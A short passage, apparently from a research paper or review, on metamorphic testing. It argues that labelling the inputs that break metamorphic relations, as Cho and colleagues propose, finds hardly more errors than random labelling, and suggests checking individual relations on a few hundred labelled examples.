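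Having people label the inputs that break a metamorphic relation, as Cho and colleagues suggest, would find few more errors than labelling inputs chosen at random, judging by their results with all 36 relations together. Within each task, seeds with wrong answers broke the relations hardly more often than seeds with correct ones. A particular relation might do better, and a team could check this on a few hundred labelled examples before relying on it.
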